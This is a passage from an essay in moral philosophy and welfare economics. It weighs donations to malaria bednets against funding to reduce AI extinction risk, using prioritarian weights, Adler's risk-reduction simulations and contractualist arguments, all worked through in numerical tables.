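People in poor countries also die younger. Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026), which uses UN projections, gives a life expectancy at birth of 55.0 years in Nigeria, 79.8 in the United States and 86.7 in Monaco. Much of the gap comes from deaths in early childhood. Roughly 60 to 70 of every 1,000 children born in low-income countries die before they turn five, compared with about 5 in high-income countries. These averages include many people who aren't poor, even in Nigeria, so they don't show how long the poorest people in each country live.

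### From consumption to a well-being level

Adler describes how to turn facts like these into a number for a whole life. We start by listing what a person has in each year, such as consumption and health, and the year they die. Income and consumption matter mainly for what they make possible, but Adler accepts them as stand-ins because governments record income much more fully than, say, whether people can do the things they value.

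Next, we turn each year's consumption into an amount of well-being. Adler gives two ways to do this. We can judge directly whether one improvement is bigger than another, or we can ask which gambles would be good for a person. Suppose living on $4 a day for certain is as good for someone as an even chance of $2 or $8. If a gamble is worth its expected well-being, going from $2 to $4 must be as large an improvement as going from $4 to $8. A logarithmic scale has this property, since every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being.

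QALYs leave out material resources, so we need to combine health with consumption. One simple way is to multiply each year's well-being by a health score between 0 and 1. Worldwide life expectancy was 73.3 years in 2023, of which people could expect to spend 62.8, or about 86%, in good health, according to World Health Organization figures in Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). Multiplying everyone's well-being by 0.86 would leave the ratio between rich and poor unchanged. But if a poor person's health averaged 0.8 and a richer person's 0.9, the ratio would grow by an eighth.

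Finally, we add up the years, although Adler considers a plain sum only a convenient simplification. He suggests we could let the order of events matter within short stretches, such as the months of one year, and then add up the stretches. Economists often give later years less weight, which he finds hard to justify because it implies that moving a good year earlier always improves a life.

### A worked example

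The following illustrative figures compare a person who lives on $3 a day for 62 years with one who lives on $50 a day for 80 years. Each year's well-being is the logarithm of the ratio of daily consumption to a reference level, the amount at which a year of life adds nothing. The example leaves out health. The middle column shows the results for someone at the average for extreme poverty.

| Reference level | $3 a day, 62 years | $1.95 a day, 62 years | $50 a day, 80 years | Ratio of the $50 life to the $3 life |
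|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 111 | 84 | 368 | 3.3 to 1 |
| $1 | 68 | 41 | 313 | 4.6 to 1 |
| $2 | 25 | −2 | 258 | 10 to 1 |
| $2.50 | 11 | −15 | 240 | 21 to 1 |

With a reference of $1, the richer person consumes almost 17 times as much but has only 3.6 times as much well-being each year. The richer person also lives longer, which raises the ratio of lifetime well-being to 4.6. Discounting later years by 3% a year would lower it to about 3.8, because the richer person's extra years come last. With logarithmic weights (γ = 1), moral weight is inversely proportional to lifetime well-being, so the ratios in the last column are also ratios of moral weight. A unit of well-being counts 4.6 times as much for the poorer person if the reference is $1, and about 10 times as much if it is $2.

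The running example has a ratio of 2.25 to 1, a smaller gap than any in the table. Its numbers could still be right, since the consumption data don't fix the reference level. But we should be suspicious of a $2 reference, because it implies that the average person in extreme poverty has a life slightly worse than no life at all, and that each extra year makes it worse still. Anyone who believed this would have no reason, for that person's own sake, to give them a bednet. The health adjustment would also work in reverse, because multiplying a year's negative value by a low health score makes the year count as less bad.

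### Why the weights need a zero

Ordinary measures of well-being have an arbitrary zero, so we can use them to compare levels and differences but not ratios. Temperature in Celsius works the same way. The difference between 10 and 20 degrees is as large as the difference between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero is just the freezing point of water. Adler shows that judgements about improvements and gambles give us a scale of this kind.

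A utilitarian choosing among policies for a fixed group of people doesn't need a zero point for well-being. If we add 100 to everybody's level, a very poor person's gain from surviving is still 20 and a better-off person's is still 32. But Atkinson's weights depend on ratios of levels, which change when we add the same amount to everyone. The table applies logarithmic weights (γ = 1) to the running example after moving all four levels up or down by the same amount.

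| Added to every level | Very poor person, early death to survival | Better-off person, early death to survival | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 6 to 26 | 39 to 71 | Very poor, by 2.4 to 1 |
| 0 | 16 to 36 | 49 to 81 | Very poor, by 1.6 to 1 |
| 39 | 55 to 75 | 88 to 120 | Neither |
| 100 | 116 to 136 | 149 to 181 | Better-off, by 1.2 to 1 |

Each person's gains and losses are the same in every row, and so is γ, but the stronger claim moves from the very poor person to the better-off one. Multiplying every level by the same number would not change who has the stronger claim. So a value of γ doesn't mean much until we know where the zero is. Two people who both adopt γ = 1 can disagree about whose life it is more important to save if they set the zero in different places.

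Adler thinks there is no "natural" zero, and that whoever sets one should state clearly how they chose it. It could be a life exactly as good as never existing, the critical level for new lives, or a special level chosen for use with Atkinson's formula, which need not match either of the others. The worked example hides this choice because the same reference level sets both the consumption at which living another year is no better than being dead and the lifetime level from which the moral weights start.

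Atkinson's weights become extreme near zero, as with the baby who dies at birth, and the formula breaks down below zero. So the moral zero has to be at or below the worst life we want to compare. If some lives are worse than never existing, as seems likely, the moral zero has to be lower than the point where life stops being good for the person living it. But lowering it reduces the priority that a given γ gives to the poor, as in the table, so the choice of zero is partly a moral choice about how much priority to give them.

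### Two reasons to give a dollar to the poor

A dollar usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. Priority to the worse off is a further reason to give money to the poor, and the two reasons are easy to confuse because they support the same choice.

If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, a small sum adds about 17 times as much well-being for the person on $3 a day as for the person on $50, because the second person consumes about 17 times as much. If we also give each unit of the poorer person's well-being 4.6 times as much weight, the sum matters about 77 times as much when it goes to that person. This is the right calculation for gifts of money if one accepts the figures.

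The 17 doesn't apply to a comparison of lives saved, because a bednet gives people years of life, not dollars. Here is how the two people compare if each gained one more year of life, with a reference of $1.

| How we weigh one extra year of life | Result |
|---|---|
| Well-being only | Richer person's year matters 3.6 times as much |
| Priority weight of 4.6 for the poorer person | Poorer person's year matters 1.3 times as much |
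| Wrongly using 17, the ratio for money, as the weight | Poorer person's year matters 4.7 times as much |
| Wrongly using 77, the combined ratio for money | Poorer person's year matters about 22 times as much |

If someone reads that a dollar is worth 77 times as much to the poor and applies that figure to a choice between malaria and AI risk, they will overstate the priority of the poor person's life by a factor of about 17. This mistake is easy to make because charities often express their results in money.

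The correct figure of 1.3 is the ratio of the two people's lifespans, 80 divided by 62. The poorer person gets less well-being from each year, but each unit of well-being counts for more, and with logarithmic weights the two effects cancel exactly. The reference level also cancels out, as long as both people's well-being stays above zero, so raising it from $1 to $2 makes extra money for the poorer person more important, but not an extra year of their life.

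This also holds for whole deaths, provided each person's life is about equally good from year to year. If the person on $3 a day and the person on $50 would both otherwise die at 30, logarithmic weights make the richer person's death about 1.35 times as important to prevent, because the richer person would lose 50 years and the poorer one 32. The same cancellation occurs in the running example, where the very poor person dies at 32 instead of 72, and the better-off person, who gains one unit a year, dies at 49 instead of 81. Under logarithmic weights, the very poor person has a stronger claim only because they lose a larger share of a normal lifespan. Their low consumption adds nothing, which is not what most people mean when they say the poor should come first. Steeper weights would make low consumption count.

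### What people say about their own lives

Consumption may be a poor guide to how people's lives go, so we can also look at how they rate their lives. In the Gallup World Poll, interviewers ask people to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best possible. Averages tend to be around 4 in very poor countries and above 7 in the richest. If we give the poorer person in the worked example a 4 for each of 62 years and the richer person a 7.5 for each of 80 years, the richer person's lifetime total is about 2.4 times as large. That ratio is much smaller than the 4.6 or 10 we got from consumption, and close to the running example's 2.25.

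But the ladder's zero is also a problem. It represents the worst possible life, which is presumably much worse than not existing, so the point where life has no value should be higher up. If that point were at 2 on the ladder, the ratio would be 3.5 to 1, and if it were at 3, it would be 5.8 to 1. A reference level of about 12 cents a day would reproduce the ladder's 2.4, but nobody could survive on that.

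Some researchers also dispute whether happiness keeps rising with income. Adler mentions research on the Easterlin paradox, which suggests that extra income above a poverty threshold may do little for happiness. If so, the logarithm exaggerates how much better off the person on $50 is than someone on $15. Researchers who work on capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, distrust happiness surveys. They wouldn't conclude that a woman who has never been to school is doing well because she says she is satisfied, since she may have learned not to expect more.

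Asking people to trade income against survival addresses the question more directly. In 2019, the research organisation IDinsight offered such choices to poor households in Ghana and Kenya, in a project funded by GiveWell. Respondents valued saving lives more highly, relative to extra income, than GiveWell's staff had assumed, and they tended to value the lives of children under five above those of older people. The preference for young children is in tension with McMahan's view that the youngest children have a weaker interest in surviving.

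GiveWell measures benefits in units of the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. Under the weights it adopted in 2020, which combined the views of donors, recipients and staff, preventing the death of a child under five is worth roughly 115 such doublings. If well-being is logarithmic in consumption, we can use a figure like this to estimate the reference level. Suppose the child, if saved, would live 60 more years on $3 a day.

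| Reference level | Doublings of a year's consumption that equal the child's life |
|---|---|
| $0.50 | 155 |
| $1 | 95 |
| $2 | 35 |

A weight of 115 implies a reference of about 80 cents and a lifetime ratio of about 4 to 1 in the worked example. A reference of $2 would mean that 35 doublings make up for a child's death, far fewer than GiveWell's weights imply. That is a better reason to reject the 10-to-1 ratio than a feeling that it is too large. The estimate is still rough, because people who put a high value on a child's life may be thinking of the parents' grief, or may refuse to set a price on it.

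The logarithmic formula implies that a year on $50 a day contains 3.6 times as much well-being as a year on $3, so saving richer people does more good. GiveWell, however, adjusts the value of preventing a death for the person's age but not for their income. A donor could defend this by saying that staying alive is equally urgent for everybody, as Nagel's test implied, or that priority to the worse off roughly makes up for the difference in well-being. On the second defence, the equal weights already include some priority to the poor, so multiplying them by a further weight for poverty would count that priority twice. A prioritarian can add such a weight to GiveWell's values for income gains without double counting, because valuing every doubling of income equally reflects only the fact that money does more for people who have less of it.

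## Does extra weight for the poor favour aid when benefits are added up?

When a donor adds up benefits, giving the poor extra weight favours Aid, because everyone Aid reaches is very poor. But in the running example the weight has to be very large before Aid does better than Protection, because Protection averts eight times as many expected deaths and a tenth of those are also among the very poor.

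Atkinson's formula turns a lifetime level of well-being, *w*, into moral value:

g(w) = w^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or ln w when γ = 1

The ex post rule gives the value of preventing one death in each group. We multiply that by the expected deaths each project averts there, then add up. Here are the steps for γ = 2, where g(w) is −1/w:

- Preventing a very poor person's death is worth 1/16 − 1/36 ≈ 0.0347.
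- Preventing a better-off person's death is worth 1/49 − 1/81 ≈ 0.00806.
- Aid is worth 1,000 × 0.0347 ≈ 34.7.
- Protection is worth 800 × 0.0347 + 7,200 × 0.00806 ≈ 85.8.

So Protection leads by about 2.5 to 1. The table expresses everything in deaths of better-off people, because these units mean nothing on their own. At γ = 2, one very poor person's death counts as much as 4.3 better-off deaths, so Aid's 1,000 count as about 4,300.

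| γ | One very poor person's death | Aid | Protection | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no priority) | 0.625 | 625 | 7,700 | Protection, 12.3 to 1 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 1 | 1,000 | 8,000 | Protection, 8 to 1 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 1.61 | 1,613 | 8,491 | Protection, 5.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 4.31 | 4,307 | 10,645 | Protection, 2.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 11,870 | 16,696 | Protection, 1.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 33.7 | 33,650 | 34,120 | Protection, 1.01 to 1 |
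| 5 | 97.6 | 97,600 | 85,280 | Aid, 1.14 to 1 |

Aid overtakes Protection when γ reaches about 4.06. The threshold rises to about 5 if we judge by people's prospects instead of by how they end up, because then hardly anyone counts as having died early and the very poor person's lowest levels are left out of the calculation.

A γ of 4 is very steep. It makes a unit of well-being at the very poor person's lowest level, 16, worth more than 600 units at the better-off person's highest, 81. Adler offers a more familiar way to judge such numbers, by asking how much money could be lost in a transfer from a richer American to a poorer one with the transfer still worthwhile. If $100 is taken from someone in the middle fifth of incomes, at least $53 has to reach someone in the poorest fifth when the worse off get no priority, since money does more for the poorer person anyway. The minimum falls to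 $37 with γ = 2 and $21 with γ = 5. Someone could believe that a γ of 4 is right, but it is far above the γ of about 1.3 that fits the Norwegian survey on mobility.

### The limit on what priority can do

The choice of formula matters less here than it may seem. Call the importance of preventing one very poor person's death, measured in better-off deaths, *r*. Any view that adds up deaths this way favours Aid only if

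1,000r > 800r + 7,200

Subtracting 800r from both sides leaves 200r > 7,200, so r has to be more than 36. The 800 deaths among the very poor that either option would avert cancel out, whatever weight they get. Aid averts 200 more deaths among the very poor than Protection does, and those 200 have to outweigh 7,200 deaths among everyone else.

This also limits how far ahead Aid can get. As r grows, the 7,200 better-off deaths matter less and the comparison approaches 1,000 very poor people against 800. However much extra weight a donor gives the very poor, Aid is therefore at most 25% better than Protection.

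If Protection cut everyone's risk by 1.2 in a million instead of one in a million, it would avert 960 expected deaths among the very poor and 8,640 among others, and r would have to exceed 216 for the weighted total to favour Aid. Above 1.25 in a million, Protection would save more of the very poor than Aid does, so giving them more weight would strengthen the case for Protection.

Someone with moderate views could still choose Aid in the example, because the γ at which one very poor death is worth 36 better-off deaths depends on where we put the zero of well-being. If we lowered all four levels by 15, a very poor person would end up at 1 after an early death and at 21 after surviving, and a better-off person at 34 or 66. One very poor death would then be worth about 67 better-off deaths at γ = 2, and Aid would win. But nearly all the extra weight would come from putting a very poor person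 who dies early so close to zero. A donor who wants to defend Aid this way needs a reason for choosing that zero other than that it gives the answer they think is right.

### Adler's simulation

The running example has two types of people and invented levels, whereas Adler uses American data to work out how much prioritarians should care about reducing different people's risk of death. He divides a model population into 25 equal groups, one for each combination of five ages from 20 to 60 and five income levels. Average incomes after taxes and benefits run from about $22,000 in the poorest fifth to about $135,000 in the richest. Each group has a typical lifetime income path and its own chances of survival, with poorer people dying younger. A year's well-being is the logarithm of that year's income in thousands of dollars, so a year on $1,000 adds nothing.

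He then calculates what he calls the social value of risk reduction, which is the moral value, per unit of risk, of slightly lowering one person's risk of dying this year. The table gives his results for 30-year-olds. Each row is scaled so that the same cut in risk for a 60-year-old in the poorest fifth has a value of 1.

| Method | Poorest fifth, aged 30 | Richest fifth, aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | 2.2 | 24.0 |
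| No priority (γ = 0) | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| γ = 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| γ = 2 | 6.5 | 3.6 |

Without priority, the rich person's safety is worth 1.8 times as much as the poor person's, because each extra year of the rich person's life contains more well-being. With logarithmic weights the two are worth the same, and with γ = 2 the poor person's safety is worth 1.8 times as much.

Age makes a bigger difference. At γ = 2, protecting a 20-year-old in the poorest fifth is worth 12.2 times as much as protecting a 60-year-old with the same relative income, up from 2.8 times with no priority. The lifetime view counts people who die young as badly off, so priority to the worse off can favour richer people over poorer ones. Even at γ = 2, protecting a 20-year-old in the richest fifth is worth 6.6 times as much as protecting a 60-year-old in the poorest.

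Adler also derives a stranger result about two people of the same age, with the same chances of survival, whose lives have gone equally well so far. If one of them will be richer from now on, her safety matters more at every value of γ, because their lives would have gone equally well if they died now, but hers would go better if they both survived. So on this view, past poverty strengthens a person's claim to be kept alive, while future poverty weakens it. People in extreme poverty usually have both, and for them the two effects work in opposite directions.

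Cost-benefit analysis, the method most governments' economists use, values a cut in risk by what the person would pay for it. Rich people will pay more, partly because they have more to lose but mostly because each dollar matters less to them, so a gap of 1.8 to 1 becomes 11 to 1 in the table. The gap would be far wider across the world. On the logarithmic scale with a reference level of $1 a day, someone living on $50 a day would pay about 60 times as much for an extra year of life as someone on $3. If we valued the deaths in the running example at that ratio, Protection would lead by more than 400 to 1.

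American agencies avoid the problem at home by valuing every life at the same average figure, about $10 million. Adler thinks no theory based only on well-being can justify this, since the same cut in risk benefits some people more than others. A defender of the single figure has to say that saving any life has equal value, however much the person benefits.

The part of the simulation closest to the choice between Aid and Protection compares policies that avert the same number of expected deaths. One policy cuts everybody's risk by 1 in 100,000. Another cuts it by 5 in 100,000 for the poorest fifth only, and another does the same for the richest fifth only. The table shows the highest cost per person at which each policy is still worth having, if everyone pays the same.

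| Method | Everyone protected | Only the poorest fifth | Only the richest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | $96 | $23 | $270 |
| No priority (γ = 0) | $50 | $36 | $68 |
| γ = 1 | $65 | $63 | $66 |
| γ = 2 | $94 | $118 | $67 |

At γ = 2, protection is worth about a quarter more when it all goes to the poorest fifth than when it is spread over everyone. In the running example, spreading it averts eight times as many deaths, which far outweighs that advantage.

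Inequality within the United States is small compared with inequality across the world, but we can't simply add people in extreme poverty to the model. Someone on $3 a day has about $1,100 a year, barely above the $1,000 at which the model treats a year of life as adding nothing. With γ = 2, preventing that person's death would count about 41 times as much as preventing the death of a typical American in the middle fifth with the same age and life expectancy. That would be enough to favour Aid, but I wouldn't rely on it because the $1,000 threshold was chosen for a model of Americans.

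### Does it matter that everyone dies together?

The analysis so far treats a one-in-a-million chance that 8 billion people die as exactly as bad as 8,000 separate deaths spread across the same groups, because the ex post formula adds up values calculated separately from each person's chances. Some prioritarians use a different method, in which it matters whether people share the same fate.

The method is called expected EDE ("equally distributed equivalent") prioritarianism. Like Otsuka and Voorhoeve's preferred form of egalitarianism, it scores each outcome by the level of well-being that would make an equally good outcome if everyone had it, then averages those levels, weighted by probability.

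In Adler's example, Ava and Barry each have an even chance of ending up at 25 or at 81. If one does well exactly when the other does badly, square-root weights make the outcome as good as both being at 49, since the square roots have the same sum (5 + 9 = 7 + 7). If they share a fate, both are at 25 half the time and both at 81 half the time, which averages 53. The shared fate therefore scores higher, although neither person's chances have changed. The ordinary ex post formula gives the two cases the same score.

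A universal risk is a shared fate on the largest scale, so this method should make it look slightly less bad. To apply it to the running example, assume that everyone alive survives apart from the deaths at issue. With square-root weights, the equivalent level is 75.69 if there is no catastrophe and 44.89 if there is. A one-in-a-million chance of avoiding that fall is worth 0.0000308. Saving 1,000 very poor people raises the equivalent level by 0.00000435, so Protection's lead falls from 8 to 1 to about 7 to 1. Steeper weights make a much bigger difference:

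| γ | Ordinary ex post formula | Expected EDE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Protection, 12.3 to 1 | Protection, 12.3 to 1 |
| 0.5 | Protection, 8 to 1 | Protection, 7.1 to 1 |
| 1 | Protection, 5.3 to 1 | Protection, 4.1 to 1 |
| 2 | Protection, 2.5 to 1 | Protection, 1.4 to 1 |
| 4 | Protection, 1.01 to 1 | Aid, 4.8 to 1 |

Aid now comes out ahead once γ exceeds about 2.3. This is because, when nearly everyone else is doing well, a few early deaths among the very poor lower the equivalent level sharply, and each further death lowers it by less. In a catastrophe, 800 million very poor people die at once, so most of their deaths add little to the total drop.

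The limit derived above therefore doesn't hold for this method. At γ = 4, Protection could avert 3,800 expected deaths among the very poor, and over 34,000 among everyone else, and still do no better than Aid, which averts 1,000. That is hard to accept, because a very poor woman who dies loses just as much if her neighbours die the same day.

Under the method, Cathy's parent can choose the suburb, but that advantage doesn't apply to a universal AI risk, because rich and poor are at different levels whatever happens.

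Adler rejects the method for another reason. It lets the verdict depend on people whom the choice doesn't affect. In his example, a choice between two policies affects only Charles and Deb, but which policy has the higher expected EDE depends on how badly off a third person, Ernie, is. Adler argues that we should decide as we would with full information, and that a fully informed adviser with prioritarian values would ignore Ernie. In the running example, the people in Ernie's position include everyone who has already died. If we add those billions to the calculation, a catastrophe changes the distribution of well-being much less, and the figures in the last column move back towards those in the middle one. It would be odd for the case for bednets to depend on whether we count the dead.

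We could also change the formula in the opposite direction, so that many deaths at once count as worse than the same number spread out. Adler mentions such "catastrophe-averse" versions of both utilitarianism and prioritarianism. They would increase Protection's lead, and he objects to them on the same ground.

### What the money might buy

In the running example, Aid and Protection cost the same by stipulation. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, give a reasonable estimate for bednets of around $4,000 per life saved, based on GiveWell's figures from 2020. The price has probably changed since then, but at that rate Aid would cost about $4 million to save its 1,000 lives.

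There's no comparable figure for Protection, because nobody can observe how much a research grant lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe. The closest comparison is Shulman and Thornley's package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. If $400 billion lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it averts at least 5 million expected deaths worldwide, at up to $80,000 each. They regard 0.1 points as a cautious assumption and think 0.5 is a better estimate, which would lower the cost to $16,000. On these figures, bednets save between 4 and 20 times as many lives per dollar, even without any extra weight for the poor.

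Yet Shulman and Thornley find that the package's benefits to Americans already alive, about $517 billion, exceed its cost. With more favourable assumptions, the benefits to all Americans are over 20 times the cost. This is compatible with the previous result because they value each American life at $7 million or more, at least 1,750 times what it costs to save a life with bednets.

The package as a whole may also be a poor guide to AI. Most of the money would go on defences against pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley think AI safety and governance might need at most $10 billion over the decade. They don't say how much of the fall in risk would come from that spending. The table shows how much it would have to reduce risk to match bednets, assuming that bednets save a life for $4,000, that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and that each dollar does as much good as the one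 before.

| Priority to the worse off | Cut in extinction risk that $10 billion must buy for Protection to win |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 percentage points |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.03 points |
| γ = 1 | 0.05 points |
| γ = 2 | 0.10 points |
| γ = 4 | 0.25 points |
| No limit | 0.31 points |

(The running example amounts to assuming 0.25 points.)

Going from no priority at all to γ = 2 makes the risk reduction Protection must achieve five times as large, but that difference is smaller than the uncertainty about the risk. Shulman and Thornley quote Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over the next hundred years, or about 1% per decade if spread evenly. Evan Hubinger's recent estimate for extinction within the next decade is over ten times as high. With γ = 1, the $10 billion would have to eliminate about a twentieth of the danger if Ord's figure is right, and less than a two-hundredth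 if Hubinger's is. Surveys don't settle the matter either. Shulman and Thornley mention that in one, machine-learning researchers gave implausibly different answers when the questions were slightly reworded.

A high risk also doesn't mean that money can reduce it. If AI is very dangerous because alignment is nearly impossible, another $10 billion might achieve less than it would in a safer world. A donor with $4 million should care about what the *next* $4 million does, which may be much less than the average if the best projects already have funding. Bednets can't keep saving lives at $4,000 each at any scale either, since $400 billion would then save 100 million people, far more than malaria kills in a decade.

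For people who add up benefits, how strongly they favour the worse off affects the choice only within a fairly narrow range, when $10 billion buys between 0.02 and 0.31 points. Below that range, Aid is better even with no priority to the poor, and above it, Protection is better whatever priority they get. Someone with moderate weights, say γ between 1 and 2, will switch from Aid to Protection somewhere between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

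### If future people count

Greaves and MacAskill say that their case for focusing on the far future still holds if the worse off get priority. This makes sense because their argument counts everyone who might ever live, and the scenarios they list range from 10^14 future lives, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10^45.

If we add the smallest scenario to the running example and count preventing the loss of one future life to extinction the same as preventing one better-off person's death, Protection preserves another 100 million lives in expectation. For Aid to be the better choice, preventing one very poor person's death would have to matter as much as preventing 500,000 better-off people's deaths, instead of 36, and no plausible form of priority goes that far.

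But nearly all of this comes from the size of the future population. If we count only people alive today, the ratio Aid needs returns to 36, and if Protection cut the risk by one in ten million instead of one in a million, the ratio would be below 1. A donor who sets future people aside therefore can't rely on Greaves and MacAskill's claim about robustness, and has to estimate how much risk the money would remove.

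## Does aid win when claims are compared person by person?

Adding up benefits favours Protection in the running example, because 8 billion tiny cuts in risk amount to more than 100,000 larger ones. Contractualists think we shouldn't add up benefits to different people. In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if we couldn't justify it to each person it affects. People can object only to what the act does to them, and they can't combine their objections into a bigger one. A donor who chose Protection would have to justify this to somebody who may die for lack of a bednet, and could only point to other people whose risk of death had each fallen by one in a million.

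### The contractualist case for bednets

Rethink Priorities build their argument for bednets in three steps, starting with harms that are certain to happen unless we prevent them. Contractualists agree that we should rescue a television worker who is receiving electric shocks, even if doing so makes any number of viewers miss part of the match. So we should prevent a few grave harms before far larger numbers of tiny ones.

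The second step extends this to risks. Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. We can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 averts two expected deaths and helping Amy averts half of one, but Amy's claim is 50 times as strong as anybody else's. Rethink Priorities think her claim probably outweighs all the others, just as the shocks outweigh the interrupted football. They measure claims ex ante, by the risk each person faces beforehand. This approach is attractive partly because it can justify mass vaccination, which makes everyone safer in advance even if the vaccine will almost certainly harm a few people.

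Finally, they apply the principle to charity and conclude that the donor should buy bednets, because bednets cut some people's risk of death by much more than work against extinction cuts anyone's.

This last step depends on the figures, so Rethink Priorities concede that work on AI could win. They doubt that most people believe both that the risk is high enough and that a donor can reduce it enough. A high risk isn't enough by itself, because contractualists care about how much the donation lowers each person's risk.

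Numbers can still matter on this view when claims are close in strength. Rethink Priorities say that a contractualist could help 1,000 people who each have a 49% risk of death before one person with a 50% risk. They build on an argument of Scanlon's that if we save one person rather than two, the second member of the pair can object that we decided as if they weren't there. Rethink Priorities think the same reasoning can work for somewhat weaker claims if we add people to the larger group one at a time. One reader replied that we can notice the extra person and still think their claim is too weak.

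### The billion-dollar patient

Another objection is that contractualism doesn't support bednets either. Suppose Mary will die painfully unless we spend $1 billion on a cure. Split among 330 million Americans, the cure would cost about $3 each, and nobody's complaint about losing $3 is nearly as strong as hers. But $3 also buys roughly one bednet, and if bednets save a life for every $4,000, the same $1 billion would save 250,000 people. Each recipient in the running example gets a 1% cut in risk, so Mary's claim is 100 times as strong as any of theirs, and a contractualist should apparently cure Mary.

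In the discussion that followed, Fischer replied that we could ask which option contractualism favours among those that donors take seriously, which don't include a billion-dollar cure for one patient. Fischer also said that people have weaker claims to large amounts of our resources than to small amounts, and that we could let any chance of death count against any other, so that many small risks together outweigh one certain death.

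That last reply supports bednets but undermines the argument against Protection. If any chance of death counts, 8 billion one-in-a-million chances count too, and Protection averts eight times as many expected deaths as Aid. To support only bednets, a contractualist has to say that a 1% risk is close enough to certain death to be relevant, though certain death is 100 times as large, but that a one-in-a-million risk isn't close enough to a 1% risk, which is 10,000 times as large. A contractualist could draw a line between those two gaps, but in Amy's case a 50-fold gap was enough to make the smaller risks irrelevant. By that standard, Mary comes before the bednets.

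Fischer accepts that contractualism may favour other health projects over the ones that effective altruists now support, and that ex ante views put identified people ahead of much larger numbers of unidentified ones. He thinks this is bad, but that every moral theory has some terrible implications and we should consult several of them. His main aim was to show that anyone who gives some credence to such views has a reason not to spend everything on reducing extinction risk. The objections are much weaker against that modest conclusion than against the claim in the paper's title.

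### How much does priority contribute?

An Aid recipient's expected gain is 6,250 times a better-off person's gain from Protection. When claims are judged ex post with square-root weights, the recipient's claim is 10,000 times as strong. The table shows how the 10,000 figure is derived.

| Source of the difference | Effect on the recipient's claim |
|---|---|
| Risk falls by 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 times as strong |
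| Early death costs 20 units instead of 32 | 0.625 times |
| Square-root weights | 1.6 times |
| All three together | 10,000 times |

Nearly all of the advantage comes from concentrating the benefit on a few people. Suppose the money instead paid for safer roads that cut the risk of early death by 1 percentage point for each of 100,000 affluent motorists. With square-root weights, each motorist's claim would also be 10,000 times as strong as anyone's claim to Protection. Someone who compares claims one at a time should therefore prefer the safer roads to Protection as well, so the argument for bednets doesn't depend on anyone being poor.

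Giving even more weight to the worse off doesn't help Aid any further. It weakens the claims of the better-off, but 800 million very poor people also have claims to Protection. A very poor woman Aid would miss is as badly off as one it would reach, and both would lose 20 units by dying early. Any extra weight for poverty strengthens both claims equally, so the ratio between them stays at 10,000. The same holds on the competing claims view if we compare the two women directly, because they are equally badly off.

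### When priority decides

Priority to the worse off can change the result only if Protection cuts risk by far more than the running example assumes. Suppose Protection lowered everyone's risk of death by 0.7 percentage points, while Aid still lowered its recipients' risk by 1 point.

| Claim | No priority | Square-root weights |
|---|---|---|
| Aid recipient | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Better-off person, to Protection | 0.224 | 0.014 |
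| Very poor person, to Protection | 0.14 | 0.014 |

On a strict pairwise view, the donor should satisfy the strongest individual claim, however many people are on each side. Without priority to the worse off, the better-off person has the strongest claim and the donor should fund Protection, but with square-root weights the Aid recipient has it and the donor should fund Aid.

This reversal can happen only when Protection cuts the risk by between 0.625 and 1 point. Below that range, the Aid recipient's claim is the strongest even without priority. Above it, very poor people have stronger claims to Protection than to Aid, and extra weight for poverty can't change the order.

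These figures compare each option with doing nothing. But Protection would also make the people Aid would reach safer, so they would be only 0.3 points less safe under Protection than under Aid. If we count only that difference, a recipient's claim falls to 0.06 without priority and 0.006 with square-root weights, and Protection wins in both columns. Priority then changes the result only when the cut is between about 0.38 and 0.5 points.

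A strict pairwise view is also very hard to accept here. With a cut of 0.7 points, Protection averts 56 million expected deaths and Aid averts 1,000. A donor who chose Aid because 0.02 is more than 0.014 would be ignoring billions of claims that are each 70% as strong as the one they satisfied. The relevance view avoids this because it lets us add up claims that are close enough in strength, as these are. The donor should therefore choose Protection, with or without priority to the worse off.

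### Which claims can we add up?

*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) defends the best-known version of the relevance view, Aggregate Relevant Claims. On this rule, a person's claim is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would be without the gain. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. We then choose the option that satisfies the largest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength. Priority to the worse off therefore affects both which claims count and how much they add.

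The rule needs a way to tell which claims are strong enough to count. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, suggests imagining ourselves in each person's place, with as much concern for our own interests as morality allows. A man may use his own medicine to save himself from paraplegia, even if a stranger needs it to survive. We can sympathise with his wish to come first, so his claim counts, and enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. A man with a headache may not put himself first, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

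John Halstead objects that this test exists only to produce the answers people already want. Voorhoeve replies that judgements about cases are part of the evidence for any moral principle, and that the test also serves to respect people equally, both by counting everyone and by considering what is at stake for each person separately. The rule adds up claims without overriding someone for the sake of others who couldn't decently ask to come first. That is a reasonable compromise, although it doesn't tell us exactly which claims may be added up.

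An online survey found that many people's answers fit the rule. Of 532 respondents, mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a philosophy mailing list, 63.9% said that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh one death but that headaches never could. Another 31.2% said that neither could, and only 4.1% said that both could, the answer that utilitarians and ordinary prioritarians must give. Voorhoeve warns that the sample isn't representative and that the survey probably attracted people interested in the question.

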